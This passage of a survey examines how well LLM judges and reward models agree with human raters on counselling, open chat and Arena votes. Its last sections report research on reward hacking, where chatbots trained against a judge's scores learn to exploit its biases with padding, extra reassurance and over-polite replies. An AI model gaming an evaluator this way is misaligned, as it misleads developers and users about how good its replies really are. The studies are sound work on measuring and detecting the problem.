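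When the judges and human raters disagreed, the judges tended to favour warm replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." According to the paper, the human raters gave more weight to whether the reply responded to the person's situation and offered a useful next step, while the judges weighed the five qualities more evenly. The rubric may partly explain this, since it presents the five qualities side by side and the human raters never saw it. Either way, these judges would rate a chatbot that relies on stock sympathy more highly than people would.

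HEART also includes 20 conversations in which the person seeking support becomes hostile. Agreement on these was 76 per cent, only slightly lower, though the sample is too small to show much. Human supporters more often named the tension or set a limit, while the language models tended to keep offering reassurance.

GPT-5.4, a newer judge, also did reasonably well on overall quality. In *ESC-Skills* (2026), its ratings of 100 support replies had a weighted kappa of 0.65 with human ratings. Fleiss' kappa among the three human raters was 0.54, although the two statistics are not directly comparable.

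### A poor session with top marks

*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether sessions follow motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients to voice their own reasons for change, mainly by reflecting back what they say and asking open questions. Language models wrote both sides of the conversations. Two raters with backgrounds in clinical psychology scored 120 of them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and two judges used the same rubric. The table shows each judge's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

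| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The judges' scores for adherence barely correlated with those of the two raters. Noisy labels cannot explain this, because the raters agreed more closely on adherence (weighted kappa of 0.79) than they did overall (0.51).

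The judges' high marks partly explain the weak correlations. GLM-5 gave the conversations written by GPT-5-Nano an average of 4.94 for adherence and 4.98 for empathy, so almost every conversation must have received a 5. Scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with the human ratings. The human raters also gave very high empathy marks, averaging above 4.9 for two of the six models, so the near-zero correlations for empathy may partly reflect how little difference there was to detect.

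GPT-5-Nano and human raters ranked two counselling sessions in opposite orders. In the first, the counsellor explores several topics and helps the client find a way of pausing when intrusive thoughts return. In the second, the counsellor answers turn after turn with variations on "That sounds like a solid plan" while the client repeats the same breathing exercise. The human marks across the six qualities total 29 out of 30 for the first session and 11 for the second, while GPT-5-Nano's total 26 and 29. Each of the second counsellor's replies is pleasant and relevant when read alone, and the fault shows only when the replies are read together.

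GPT-5-Nano is a small model, and stronger judges may do better. In *TherapyGym* (2026), the best judge's scores for whole sessions correlated at about 0.56 with clinicians' scores on a standard scale for cognitive therapy. The clinicians rated 11 of the separate skills on that scale, whereas StoryMI's judges gave a single mark for adherence. Rating skills separately may make the task easier, but the two projects also used different judges, therapies and conversations.

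### Empathy and ethical guidance under pressure

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in conversations that become more heated. A language model played users who start out uncertain about something they have done or might do, then blame others, challenge the chatbot and finally refuse to change their minds. Some chatbots repeated the same refusal word for word, and others offered a line of sympathy followed by a general moral rule.

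GPT-4o scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities. To check its scores, three trained annotators rated 70 of the dialogues with the same rubric. The second column of the table gives the reliability of the annotators' average, and the last column gives GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with that average.

| Quality | Reliability of human average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
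| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 |

In Deng and colleagues' data, annotators were about as consistent on ethical guidance as on tone. This does not support their suggestion that GPT-4o did worse on ethical guidance because people agree less about it. GPT-4o seems to have found ethical guidance itself harder to judge. It can recognise kind or polite language in a single reply, but to judge ethical guidance, it has to work out what the user is trying to excuse and whether the chatbot has dealt with it.

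GPT-4o's result for empathy looks far better than the judges' results in StoryMI. The range of quality among the chatbots probably explains much of the difference. Deng and colleagues included Cosmo-3B, a small chatbot that averaged 4.2 for empathy, while GPT-4o's own replies averaged 7.4. When chatbots differ this much, a judge can get a good correlation by separating weak ones from strong ones, even if it cannot tell two competent replies apart.

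Deng and colleagues also argue that long, repetitive replies received undeserved marks for engagement. Llama 2 averaged 170 tokens per reply and scored 7.5, slightly more than Llama 3, which averaged 70 tokens and scored 7.2. But Emotional-Llama averaged 112 tokens and scored only 6.8, so length alone did not determine the score.

### Visible behaviour and clinical judgment

General-purpose judges are most reliable when they rate qualities that correspond to something visible in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, crowd workers and several judges rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 qualities. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median weighted kappa of 0.60 with the experts' middle rating. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts.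 The judge was clearly a better choice than untrained raters for this task.

The results varied widely across qualities. The judge's kappa was 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which mostly means spotting questions. It was 0.17 for whether the supporter dismissed the person's feelings, although pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. The 0.17 is a rough estimate because only 50 conversations included this question. A dismissive reply can sound friendly, as when one supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as nothing special, but one crowd worker took it as validation.

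Judges can also follow some clinical distinctions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two judges agreed with the average of two clinically trained raters (kappa 0.63 to 0.72) on whether a reply soothes, reframes or endorses what a person says. The raters agreed with each other more on soothing (0.80) than on endorsing (0.40). As in HEART, the judges had an easier target than the raters did, so their higher kappa for endorsing does not show that they were better at it.

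The reliability of judges on safety is less certain. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with individual clinicians more often than they agreed with each other about overall preference, but less often about safety. On safety, the judge was much closer to the clinicians' majority view than to their individual views.

General judges seem able to track questions, advice, expressions of warmth and whether a conversation moves forward. Expert labels seem most necessary for assessing adherence to a therapeutic method, ethical guidance and politely dismissive replies, and they are a sensible precaution for safety. It is unclear how much a reward model trained on expert labels would improve on a general judge, because PsyCoPref's labels came from GPT-4o and PRMB tested only general evaluators. Experts' opinions of a reply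 also do not measure whether clients get better.

Collecting expert labels is difficult because experts can disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate eight qualities of 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes beforehand, but their agreement was still low, with a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.09 and 0.30 depending on the quality. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

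The disagreement was often consistent. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. A reward model trained on the average of their scores would learn a standard that neither of them holds. A model with rater-specific weights, like those in LLM-Rubric, could learn each psychiatrist's standard separately, but the developer would still have to decide which one the chatbot should meet.

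## Open-ended chat with the public

Expert ratings of counselling are scarce, but ordinary users have cast millions of votes on chatbots' answers to all kinds of questions. Many of these votes come from Arena, a public website long known as Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and two anonymous chatbots reply side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either chatbot, calling a tie, or marking both replies as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal the chatbots' names.

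Nobody gives the members of the public who vote on replies a rubric or checks their expertise, and each pair of replies normally gets a single vote. A reward model trained on these votes therefore specialises in the voters' tastes rather than in a particular subject.

### Level in 2024

In 2024, prompted judges predicted Arena votes about as well as the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, built from 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on 20 chatbots. It measures how often each evaluator picked the winner, leaving out ties, and how closely its ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking. The table gives some of the results for the harder prompts from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

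| Evaluator | Votes predicted (%) | Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 67.3 | 0.97 |
| Athene 70B, the best reward model | 66.6 | 0.93 |
| A rule that looks only at length | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 56.6 | 0.95 |

The judges' lead over Athene is about the size of the margin of error. The last two rows are more surprising, because Skywork predicted fewer votes correctly than the length rule but ranked the chatbots almost as well as the judges did. Skywork's mistakes were apparently closer to random, while the length rule consistently favoured the same chatbots.

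The relevant column depends on what the evaluator is used for. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models choose between replies by Llama 3.1 8B, trained a separate copy of Llama on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 Arena votes on the results. In this small sample, the share of votes a reward model had predicted was the best predictor of how much people liked the chatbot trained on its choices, while the ranking correlation had almost no predictive value. The best copy scored 38 points above the original Llama, so people would prefer it about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original.

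### AutoEval, step by step

Arena now has its own reward model, which it trained on millions of votes. The model is pointwise but learns from pairwise votes. In a service called AutoEval, Arena uses this model to place a new chatbot on the leaderboard before enough people have voted on it:

1. Arena samples prompts that visitors really sent, along with the replies they saw.
2. The new chatbot answers the same prompts, and its answers replace the replies labelled B.
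3. The reward model scores both replies to each prompt, and a formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability, called a soft vote.
4. Arena combines the soft votes on the new chatbot with human votes on all the others, and computes the ranking in the usual way.

If the reward model scores the opponent's reply 0.9 and the new chatbot's reply 1.3, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 0.4 into a 60 per cent chance that the new chatbot wins, so it gets 0.6 of a win and its opponent 0.4. Giving the whole vote to the higher-scoring reply would distort the ranking. A new chatbot that was slightly better on every prompt, with a 55 per cent chance of winning each vote, would win every match, and its rating would rise sharply. With soft votes, it gets credit for 55 per cent of the matches, about what it would get from people.

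The fourth step limits the effect of the reward model's errors. Only the new chatbot's position depends on the model's scores, because people still determine the order of the others. Arena marks the provisional scores as automatic and updates them as human votes arrive. The whole process takes less than an hour, while live voting takes days.

### How much better than a judge?

Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences "8–10% more accurately" than judges based on Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This gain could be relative or in percentage points. If a judge predicted 68 per cent of votes correctly, as the best judges did in 2024, a relative gain would put the reward model at 73 to 75 per cent, and a gain in points would put it at 76 to 78. Arena is also describing its own product, and it doesn't give the judges' prompts or explain how it counted ties. Stronger judges now exist,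 so the lead may have shrunk.

A gain of this size is plausible, though. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on Arena prompts where a person had picked a clear winner. A proprietary model chose the same winner on 74 per cent of 376 general prompts, and a public one did so on 60 per cent. On maths prompts, the figures were 88 and 71 per cent. The comparison did not include a language model judge, but it shows that votes are more predictable than the public reward models' results suggest.

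The test of AutoEval's rankings is stronger evidence. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score only chatbots released after that date. The correlation between the automatic and live rankings was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 chatbots, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 per cent of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On the usual Elo scale, people prefer a chatbot with a 10-point lead only 51.4 per cent of the time, so AutoEval detects differences too small for a single user to notice. Neither AutoEval nor the live votes can separate chatbots within 5 points of each other.

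However, the 0.98 doesn't show that millions of votes were necessary. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.96 and 0.97 in 2024 without training on votes, although they were judging different chatbots. Arena compares its reward model with newer judges only on single votes, so a well-prompted judge might have produced nearly the same leaderboard.

A prompted judge could also use AutoEval's best idea, which is to keep the human votes on older chatbots. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a method that fits human votes and the verdicts of ten judges together on 19 chatbots, then ranks a twentieth using only the judges' verdicts. Running this method and AutoEval on the same new chatbots would show how much the reward model adds.

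### Votes that change their meaning

The first difficulty Arena lists in learning from live votes is that people's preferences drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies this with Arena data, and its subtitle refers to "rising standards". Many of the chatbots on the site are fixed versions that stay there for months, so if people judge them more harshly over time, changes in the chatbots can't be the cause.

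A general rise in standards shouldn't affect a ranking much, because it makes every chatbot look worse. A change in taste matters more. If people came to prefer shorter answers, for example, a reward model trained on old votes would still favour chatbots that write long ones. Arena says that training has to combine the breadth of old votes with the trends in recent ones. Giving recent votes too much weight would waste most of the data, and giving them too little would leave the model out of date.

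A tie can mean that two replies are equally good or equally bad, and a reward model that learns only from score gaps can't distinguish the two cases. Arena says that ties need explicit modelling but does not explain its method.

Votes on longer conversations are also hard to interpret. If a chatbot misreads a request, needs two corrections, and then gives an excellent answer, the visitor may still vote against it because it wasted her time. A reward model trained to attribute that vote to the last reply would learn to score an excellent answer as bad. Arena acknowledges that a final vote may reflect earlier turns and that it is difficult to tell which behaviour decided it.

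Even without these problems, the task gets harder over time because competition leads chatbots to improve. As they do, obvious failures become rarer and more votes depend on small differences.

### Ten qualities from 185 conversations

Most developers don't have a website with millions of votes. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams had very few ratings for training an evaluator. The contest was part of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12). Evaluators had to score whole conversations between students and chatbots on ten qualities, including relevance, empathy and curiosity. Teams had 185 conversations for development and 120 for the test, and could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

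Elizabeth and colleagues had only one rating per conversation for training their regression models. They kept half of the ratings for validation, which left about 60 training conversations for most qualities. To get more training data, they added 244 conversations from two older collections and matched the labels by hand. For instance, they used the older "topic depth" ratings as ratings of "talent."

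The table compares their regression models with the organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama model with eight billion parameters. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Quality | Trained, validation | Trained, test | Prompted Llama, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| Proactivity | 0.79 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
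| Average of all ten, ignoring signs | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The trained models did very well on four qualities in validation but lost nearly all of that success in testing. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting, and also note that the test ratings used different scales. A different scale wouldn't lower a Spearman correlation by itself, but it may mean that the raters answered different questions.

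The validation results may have been misleading. On these four qualities, most of the development scores lay between 6 and 10 even though the scale ran to 100, possibly because some raters used a ten-point scale and others a hundred-point one. If so, a model could get a high correlation just by recognising which batch a conversation came from, which would not help on the test set.

The prompted model's win is not very convincing either. The contest ignored the sign of each correlation, so an evaluator got credit even if it ranked conversations backwards. The baseline's correlation for trust, for example, was −0.11. With the signs included, the average correlation is 0.12 for the baseline and 0.13 for the trained models. On a test of 120 conversations, even random scores would average about 0.07 if the signs were ignored. Both kinds of evaluator seem to have done badly.

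All the automatic evaluators favoured the Mistral chatbot, while people ranked it much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this probably explains most of the drop between development and test. The development conversations dated from early 2023 and early 2024, and the test conversations from late 2024, after Mistral and other new chatbots had joined. The regression models had no ratings of Mistral's conversations to learn from, but the prompted models also had none and made the same mistake, so old labels can't be the whole explanation.

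### Thirteen thousand ratings of one chatbot

A larger set of ratings helped, but less than one might expect. *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) used about 13,000 conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot that competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize contest. Users could end the conversation at any time and rate it from 1 to 5. The table gives Pearson correlations with these ratings on about 1,300 held-out conversations.

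| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model (7 billion parameters) | 0.225 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.264 |
| Conversation length and six features | 0.308 |
| Panel of Experts, after fine-tuning | 0.325 |
| Length, features and Panel of Experts | 0.387 |
| All of these except the prompted model | 0.404 |

The six features include whether the user was angry, whether the user corrected the chatbot, and whether the conversation kept repeating itself. A small language model detected them, and a regression model combined them with the number of turns, much as PARADISE did in 1997. The Panel of Experts is an older evaluator built from a small text-reading model and trained on five other dialogue datasets.

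The best combination accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in users' ratings (0.404²). Part of the rest is probably noise that no evaluator could predict. Each conversation has one rating from one user, so nobody can measure how consistent the ratings are or work out the agreement ceiling. Some of the predictors are also of limited use to developers. Length, for example, helps to predict a user's rating of a finished conversation, but a developer can't use it to decide which of two replies the chatbot should give next.

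The Panel of Experts results are the clearest evidence for collecting labels in the setting where the evaluator will be used. Before fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the users' ratings was about −0.05 in cross-validation, so its earlier training alone did not let it predict them. After fine-tuning on roughly 7,000 of the Alexa conversations, the correlation rose to 0.31.

The prompted model had a different problem, giving most conversations a 2 or a 3 and never a 5, even though its prompt described what users meant by each score. Conforto-López and colleagues suggest that it was comparing a 2023 chatbot with the better ones in its training data. If so, a prompted judge's standards can also differ from the public's, in this case because they were too recent. The model was small, and the researchers avoided proprietary models to protect users' data, so a leading judge might have done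 much better.

### Replies that people like equally

Users' votes are hard to predict partly because many replies are about equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this with far more opinions per item than usual. For each of 50 open-ended prompts like "Write a metaphor about time", 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed, which limits how well any evaluator can predict a single person's choice.

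Jiang and colleagues then tested six general reward models and two judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two rubrics. Across all 500 pairs, the best reward model's score gaps had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with people's average preference. The other five reward models ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and GPT-4o reached 0.24 with its better rubric. On the 300 pairs that people found most similar in quality, the best reward model's correlation fell to 0.21 and GPT-4o's to 0.18. Correlations also fell on the pairs people disagreed about most.

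Some of this fall comes from the selection itself, because removing the clear cases leaves less variation to predict, which lowers any imperfect evaluator's correlation. The two groups of pairs must also overlap, because people who are evenly divided have an average preference near zero. But noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation. Even if one person's reliability were only 0.1 on these pairs, the mean of 25 people would have a reliability of 0.74, and a perfect evaluator could reach a correlation of 0.86.

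A much simpler measure, how predictable a reply was to an ordinary language model, did better than most of the evaluators. Jiang and colleagues also scored the replies this way with each of 56 models, and the scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 with people's preferences on the full set of pairs. Five of the six reward models, though trained on preferences, did worse than every one of the 56.

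Arena claims that judges struggle when neither reply is clearly better, while its own reward model still captures what people prefer. Jiang and colleagues found both kinds of evaluator weak in such cases, but their reward models had learned from general preference data, not from Arena's millions of live votes, and GPT-4o is an old judge. Arena's model may be better in these cases, but Arena gives no separate accuracy figure for them.

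### What volume and freshness buy

Detecting small preferences takes many votes. If people prefer a short answer to a factual question 55 per cent of the time, it takes nearly 400 votes on such questions to distinguish this preference reliably from an even split. A set of 185 conversations is too small to reveal even one preference of this size, let alone different ones for recipes, legal questions and poems. Millions of votes can reveal thousands of them. These small preferences matter most for predicting single votes between good replies, where obvious faults no longer decide the result.

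It is less clear how much of Arena's advantage comes from the volume of data and how much from the close match between training and use. Its reward model learns from the same website, the same public and the same kinds of prompts that it later scores. The Alexa ratings suggest that the match alone helps a lot, since a few thousand conversations with the right chatbot made a previously useless evaluator useful. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which predicts people's preferences between AI-built websites, makes the similar point that a reward model can be more accurate than a ready-made judge if it has enough data from the task itself.

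Fresh votes let an evaluator follow changes in the chatbots and in the public. AutoEval's test shows that a reward model can still rank chatbots released after its data ended, but the test covers only months. Frick and colleagues point out that a live source also lets researchers collect a new test set at any time. New votes can't have leaked into an evaluator's training data, and researchers can use them to check whether it still agrees with current chatbot users.

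## New systems, new criteria and use as a training signal

An evaluator can agree well with human raters when a developer first tests it, but stop agreeing with them once the developer uses it on newer chatbots, changes what counts as a good reply, or trains a chatbot to score higher on it.

### Newer chatbots

Developers train and test evaluators on replies from the chatbots that exist at the time. Suppose that in a set of rated tutoring replies, the worse ones often contain arithmetic mistakes. A reward model can do well on this set just by learning to penalise mistakes. If the next generation of tutors rarely makes any, the reward model has little basis for ranking their replies, even though teachers still prefer some to others. This change in the replies being evaluated is called distribution shift. Prompted judges can also do worse on new chatbots than on old ones, as happened in the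 DSTC12 contest.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges trained on older language models' replies evaluate those of newer models, using maths problems and knowledge questions with known answers. On the maths problems, the older, weaker models were right 17 to 26 per cent of the time and the newer, stronger ones 42 to 50 per cent. Judges had to pick the correct reply from two by the same model. The researchers trained three base models on the older replies, using three training methods for each, and all nine judges did worse on the newer replies than on the older ones.

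That drop could mean that the training data were out of date, or that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues therefore trained other judges on the newer replies and compared them with the old judges on the same test. Fresh training data helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, although the gain was minimal with the simplest training method. The updated judges also lost little accuracy on the older replies. For two of the three base models, training an old judge further on newer replies worked about as well as starting again. These effects may be larger or smaller in dialogue, where there is usually no single correct answer.

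### Fine-tuned judges away from their own tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about specialised evaluators in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets and on several outside ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except for Prometheus's own test, where it gives a Pearson correlation.

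| Judge | On its own test | GPT-4 on the same test | On MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 84.2 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM | 69.0 | 75.8 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J | 53.6 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus | 0.86 | 0.74 | 53.2 |

GPT-4 scored 66.9 on MT-Bench, which has conversations of more than one turn. All four fine-tuned judges had trained on single exchanges.

Huang and colleagues write that fine-tuned judges could surpass GPT-4 on their own tests, but only Prometheus clearly did. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for that test, so Prometheus had apparently learned to match one dataset's scores better than a later version of GPT-4 could. On another benchmark, where the wrong answer in each pair looked more polished, the four fine-tuned judges were right on only 17 to 47 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the type of pair, while GPT-4 was right on 64 to 77 per cent.

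Changing the criteria also made little difference to the fine-tuned judges. Auto-J judged factual accuracy in dialogue correctly 63.1 per cent of the time with a prompt specific to that criterion, compared with 64.5 per cent with its usual general prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that training had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, an ordinary text classifier about a twentieth of the judges' size, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3 per cent on JudgeLM's test.

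Their remedy was to send GPT-4 the half of the items on which the fine-tuned judge was least confident. Across four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's average accuracy from 69.7 to 77.5 per cent, close to the 78.9 per cent that GPT-4 reached alone. The remedy works only if the judge is unsure when it is wrong. All these models are now old, but CharacterRM's fall on a new role-play test shows that the problem also affects judges that do not write verdicts.

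### Changing the criterion

A developer can give a prompted judge a new rule by editing its prompt, but has to retrain an ordinary reward model to add one.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026), Biskupski and Kleber tested five specialised evaluators on custom criteria, such as whether a reply could damage a brand's reputation. Only one, Prometheus 2, was a fine-tuned judge. The others were safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless: Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma. Each of the five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model about as large as most of them.

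The safety classifiers' results are unsurprising, because their developers did not design them to follow extra instructions. Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories it was built for. Prometheus 2 is supposed to accept custom criteria, so its poor result is more informative. However, Biskupski and Kleber asked it for yes-or-no verdicts, a format it had not been trained on. One person labelled all 534 items, and none was a longer conversation. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about reward models for dialogue.

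Developers can also train a reward model to take the rule as part of its input. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on rankings of replies under 150 written principles, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. On 50 new principles, it ordered 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5. Three ordinary reward models scored 63 to 71 per cent, and the general-purpose model that RewardAnything started from scored 71.

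RewardAnything writes out its reasoning before its scores, so it is closer to a fine-tuned judge than to an ordinary reward model. The test also favoured the two leaders. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, produced the labels by consensus and two people then checked them, and RewardAnything had trained on labels made in a similar way. Still, the result shows that specialised training doesn't have to fix the criterion permanently.

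### Does the judge follow the new rule?

It is easy to change a judge's criterion by editing its prompt, but its verdicts may not change to match. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the criterion for judging the reply, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8 per cent of one model's replies and 32.2 per cent of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a reply that never mentions a drug, for instance, fails both a criterion to recommend it and a criterion to advise against it.

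The judge in this experiment was Qwen2.5 7B, the same model that beat the specialised evaluators on custom criteria. A model can evidently follow instructions better than those evaluators without following them well. Qwen2.5 7B is small and old, and stronger judges probably do better, but developers shouldn't assume that they do.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers twice, once using five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on 91.5 per cent of pairs. This may only mean that the criteria matched the standards the judges already applied. If so, a criterion that conflicts with those standards could change the rankings more, or the judges could be less likely to follow it.

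A new rule can also conflict with an old one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), researchers told judges not to pick a winner when the criteria favoured different replies. In all 577 cases where a judge consistently picked one anyway, it chose the reply that met more of the criteria, which the instructions ruled out. A tutoring company that adds "explain the method if the pupil has an exam soon" to a prompt that already says "never give away the method" should therefore state which rule takes priority. It also needs to compare the judge's verdicts with people's again, because changing the rubric changes what the judge measures (*PReMISE*, 2026).

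### Why a high score selects errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the reply's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases and noise together make up the error. Suppose a chatbot writes four replies to one message:

| Reply | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
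| A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The evaluator's errors average zero, but it gives the highest score to Reply B, whose true quality is no better than the average of the four. A reply can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and usually both contribute.

Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set tends to increase the error in its score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of 16 scores will on average be about 2.5 points above the mean. Half of that lead is error, but the chosen reply is still about 1.25 points better than average, so selecting by an imperfect score can be worthwhile.

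Training carries more risk because it repeats the selection thousands of times, and the chatbot learns whatever the winning replies have in common. It can learn to exploit a consistent bias in the evaluator, but not noise that changes from one call to the next. Suppose each extra sentence of reassurance makes a reply 0.2 points worse but increases the evaluator's overrating by 0.5 points, so the score rises by 0.3 points. Ten extra sentences then raise the score by 3 points while making the reply 2 points worse, which is an example of reward hacking. The original test may not have revealed the bias, because the human raters may never have seen a reply with that much reassurance.

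### Training against a judge of everyday dialogue

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (January 2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to predict what a person would say next in dialogues about work, school and daily life. The same model, without the extra training, compared each prediction with the real reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and one for including the same information.

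The researchers had chosen these two criteria, meaning and information, after comparing judges with people on 50 samples. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations above 0.5 with human ratings on both, but only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so they dropped those two. Claude was too expensive to use in training, and they chose the small Qwen model because its scores for meaning and information also had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. This is limited evidence that Qwen agrees with people. If Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with Claude's, and Claude's had a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, the correlation between Qwen's scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

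During training, the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 replies from each trained model with the real ones, without knowing which were which. A model that writes as naturally as people do should win about half the time.

| What the model learned from | Wins against the real reply (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.5 |
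| The judge's scores | 0 |
| The judge's scores, with reasoning | 0 |
| Real replies | 47.25 |
| Real replies, with reasoning | 49.75 |

The models trained on the judge's scores wrote long, over-polite replies and never won. Filters and a length term in the reward stopped some of these habits, but the models developed others. The last two rows are too close to rank on 100 samples.

Part of the failure came from the choice of criteria. The judge scored replies on meaning and information, while people chose the more natural and appropriate reply, so padding did not lower the model's score as long as the information was there. The judge was also small, and the same tricks worked less well on Claude. But Gandhi and colleagues did not train a model against Claude, and such training could have produced replies that exploited Claude's weaknesses.

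A dialogue system can learn directly from real replies, without an evaluator, when the aim is to talk as people do. But a tutoring company would need a large collection of good tutors' replies to do this.

### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the chatbots.

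Agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted how well a judge worked as a training signal. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, given written criteria for each request, reached an alpha of 0.90 with gpt-oss-120b, while a reasoning judge with four billion parameters reached 0.86. Yet chatbots trained on the larger judge's scores kept improving by its standard but eventually got worse by gpt-oss-120b's, whereas those trained on the smaller judge's scores improved by both. Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

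However, the reasoning judges' apparent success was misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one high-scoring chatbot and found that it had learned to exploit the judges instead of answering well. Its outputs also scored highly on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1, so an evaluator that plays no part in training can still share the weakness a chatbot learns to exploit. The experiment did not use human raters, who would have been a better final check.

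A more accurate judge doesn't always provide a better training signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges mark medical and scientific answers either true or false on each criterion, or from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the 0-to-10 marks were less accurate, but models trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. The training method learns from differences in marks between eight answers to the same question, and true-or-false marks produced more ties. Most of the gains were small, and another language model measured them.

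### Which kind of evaluator is more exposed?

Chatbots can learn to exploit both reward models and language model judges during training. According to research summarised in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising too hard for a reward model's score eventually lowers true quality, and chatbots trained on a judge's rubric learn to satisfy its wording while their replies get worse overall. *Echo-N1* reports trouble with both a prompted judge and reward models.

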